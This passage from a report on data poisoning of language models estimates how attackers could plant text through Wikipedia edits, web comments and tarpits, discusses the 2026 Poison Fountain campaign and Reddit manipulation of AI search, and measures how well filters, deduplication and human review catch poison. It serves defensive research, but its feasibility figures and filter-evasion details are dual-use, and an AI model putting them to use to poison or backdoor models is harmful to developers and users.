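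The researchers proposed copying the articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 89.5% of them from a single badly timed edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each copy back for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators. Volunteers catch about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the number left in the copy to about a fifth. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

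### From a comment section to a training corpus

Attackers can add text to websites they don't own by posting comments. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text in public comment sections would end up in pretraining data. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real websites, they replaced comments in the stored copies with short questions and answers. They then processed the pages with tools used for Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus.

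The planted text survived the conversion from web page to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for format, language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013$$

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting, but note that websites may have protections against it that the stored pages don't show.

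The filters rejected most of the poisoned pages for reasons unrelated to the planted text. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%.

It is also unclear whether 250 such documents would be enough. The figure comes from Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain about 3% as much poisoned text.

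Advertisements can carry an attacker's text to many websites, but Common Crawl saves each page before the advertisements load, so the text never reaches the corpus. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed poison meant to make a model produce nonsense but preserved about two thirds of the false or biased claims.

### The campaigns of 2026

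In January 2026, Landymore's *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* reported the launch of a service that gives website owners a stream of faulty training data to feed to AI companies' crawlers. Its organisers say they want to damage AI systems. By August, a Reddit group about data poisoning had 46,000 followers, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

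In the best-known result of these campaigns, AI-generated search results from DuckDuckGo falsely reported in June that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, attributes this partly to a campaign of false posts on Reddit and partly to the AI's mistakes in combining its sources. An AI search tool looks up web pages when a user asks a question, so false posts can affect its answers without any training. The false report is therefore not evidence that anyone has poisoned a model's training data. Businesses also try to influence AI search this way. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, describes peptide sellers who spammed a Reddit forum to do so.

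The size of the training corpus offers no protection here, because the answer depends on the few pages that the search returns. If three out of ten repeat a false claim, 30% of the material is false, however much text the model was trained on. But this tampering is easier to undo, because the false pages can't affect new answers once they are gone from the search results, whereas a poisoned model may need further training.

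In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that such material was reaching training data by searching for output from Poison Fountain, the service that Landymore described, and from "tarpits", which trap crawlers in an endless series of generated pages. Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026 contained 564 different documents from three websites whose owners or users had mentioned them on Reddit. Of these, only 14 came from Poison Fountain. Another 4,353 documents came from websites run by the developer of a tarpit called Iocaine.

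The researchers also searched part of FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset, and found one tarpit page among more than 443 million documents. FineWeb's data ended in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so they could not tell from this search whether the service's output gets into such datasets.

The figure of 564 isn't comparable to the 250 documents that installed a backdoor, because those documents all taught one response to one trigger, whereas tarpit pages are mostly random text. Poison Fountain's errors have no common trigger either, so ordinary text and correct code should counteract them, as in other attacks on general quality. Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on the material, so its effect is unknown.

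### How much a filter has to catch

Suppose an attacker plants m documents on the web, a crawler collects each with probability s, and a filter removes a share r of those. The expected number that reach training is

$$m\,s\,(1-r)$$

To keep this number below the k documents that an attack needs, the filter must catch more than 1 − k/(ms) of them. With k at 250, the required catch rates are:

| Planted documents | Share crawled | Documents collected | Filter must catch more than |
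|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 10% | 250 | 0% |
| 2,500 | 50% | 1,250 | 80% |
| 2,500 | 100% | 2,500 | 90% |
| 25,000 | 100% | 25,000 | 99% |
| 250,000 | 100% | 250,000 | 99.9% |

The formula gives an average, so a filter that barely meets the requirement will fail about half the time. A catch rate of 92% in the third row would let through 200 documents on average, and chance alone would hardly ever raise the number to 250. These estimates assume the filter catches or misses each document independently. If all the poisoned documents follow the same pattern, it may catch nearly all of them or nearly none.

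Dataset size doesn't affect the catch rate a filter needs, but it does affect the number of false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean documents would flag ten million in a corpus of a billion. If it also caught 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents, only about one flagged document in 4,400 would be poisoned. Checking every flagged document by hand, at a minute each, would take more than 80 years of full-time work. In a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, the same filter would wrongly flag about 100, which one person could check in under two hours.

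A developer can avoid checking flagged documents by deleting them all. Losing 1% of a web corpus at random would matter little, since developers already discard most of what they crawl. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, FineWeb's filters kept only 8.7% of raw Common Crawl pages, many of which were not in English. But false alarms are seldom random. The same filters kept just 0.3% of a sample of genuine technical documentation. If a stricter filter removes much of the clean text on a rare subject, less of it is left to counteract the remaining poison.

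### What existing filters remove

Developers designed most filters to find well-formed, useful text rather than poison. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain and had three people check a sample of 322. About 68% of the sample contained at least one error, such as an invented fact or faulty program logic. The researchers then ran the responses through four published sets of filters.

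| Material | Kept by FineWeb's filters | Kept by C4's filters | Kept by DCLM's filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the Poison Fountain text reads like technical documentation. The filters rejected it mainly for its format, and none rejected it for its errors. Changing only the punctuation of one kind of tarpit page raised its survival rate under FineWeb's filters from 16.4% to 91.9%.

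The fourth set of filters comes from StarCoder2, a family of language models for program code. It kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Errors were about as common in the Poison Fountain code that passed (65.2%) as in all of Poison Fountain's code (66.5%). If someone uploaded 2,500 Poison Fountain files to public collections and a crawler found them all, about 2,340 would pass the filters.

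Three published poisoning attacks produced similar results. The filters passed poisoned examples and clean versions of the same examples at rates that differed by at most 6.4 percentage points.

Even a filter that can't tell poison from clean text may help against some attacks. If it removes 90% of both, the poisoned share stays the same, but the number of poisoned documents falls tenfold. That could stop a backdoor that needs a fixed number of examples, though it wouldn't help against an attack that depends on the poisoned share. The benefit shrinks if the developer replaces the lost text by crawling more of the web and collects more poison in the process.

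### Duplicates, origins and trusted sources

Deduplication, which removes repeated or nearly identical documents, hinders an attacker who plants the same page many times. Of the 179 pages that Common Crawl saved from one home-made tarpit, only 55 were distinct. But deduplication would remove only 16 of the 525 pages saved from Poison Fountain and Nepenthes, another tarpit, because both generate new text for each request or address. Deduplication also made no difference to the planted comments in Graf and colleagues' test, probably because each comment was on a different page.

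Records of where each document came from let a developer exclude a whole website. This would have removed all 564 documents from the three websites in Zhang and colleagues' study. However, they found those websites through public posts, so their results don't show how many undisclosed ones a developer would miss. Excluding whole websites also works poorly against comments scattered across thousands of ordinary sites. For such comments, Graf and colleagues suggest removing comment sections before training, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. They did not measure how well either works.

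Giving less weight to a source means including fewer of its documents. If a developer included each document from unfamiliar websites with a probability of one in ten, about 250 of 2,500 poisoned documents on those websites would remain, along with about a tenth of the clean text.

The estimates for Wikipedia show that even a trusted source can contain poison. Developers often give trusted sources more weight by repeating their text during training, which repeats any poison as well. If they used Wikipedia five times, 50 poisoned articles would appear 250 times, although repeated copies may be less effective than 250 different documents.

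### Human review and official guidance

Developers can also have people read a random sample. If a share ε of the documents is poisoned, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/ε when ε is small. With 250 poisoned documents, the necessary sample grows in proportion to the dataset:

| Dataset size N | Poisoned share | Documents to read for a 95% chance |
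|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | about 120 |
| 1 million | 0.025% | about 12,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.000025% | about 12 million |

Random sampling is therefore practical for most fine-tuning sets but not for a web corpus. Reading a few pages from each website would take less work and could expose a site whose pages are all poisoned, but it would probably miss a single planted comment.

Whoever checks the documents also has to recognise the poison. In Zhang and colleagues' check of 322 documents, the three people agreed almost perfectly about which ones contained errors, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Six language models given the same instructions scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human judgements, too low to replace the human readers. But the people knew what kinds of error to look for, and most of the documents had some. Finding one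 poisoned document among thousands of clean ones would be harder.

Official guidance offers limited help with these choices. The International AI Safety Report treats recent experiments as evidence against relying on dataset size for protection. But *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* notes that the report's editions focus on assessing risks and do not examine technical countermeasures in depth.
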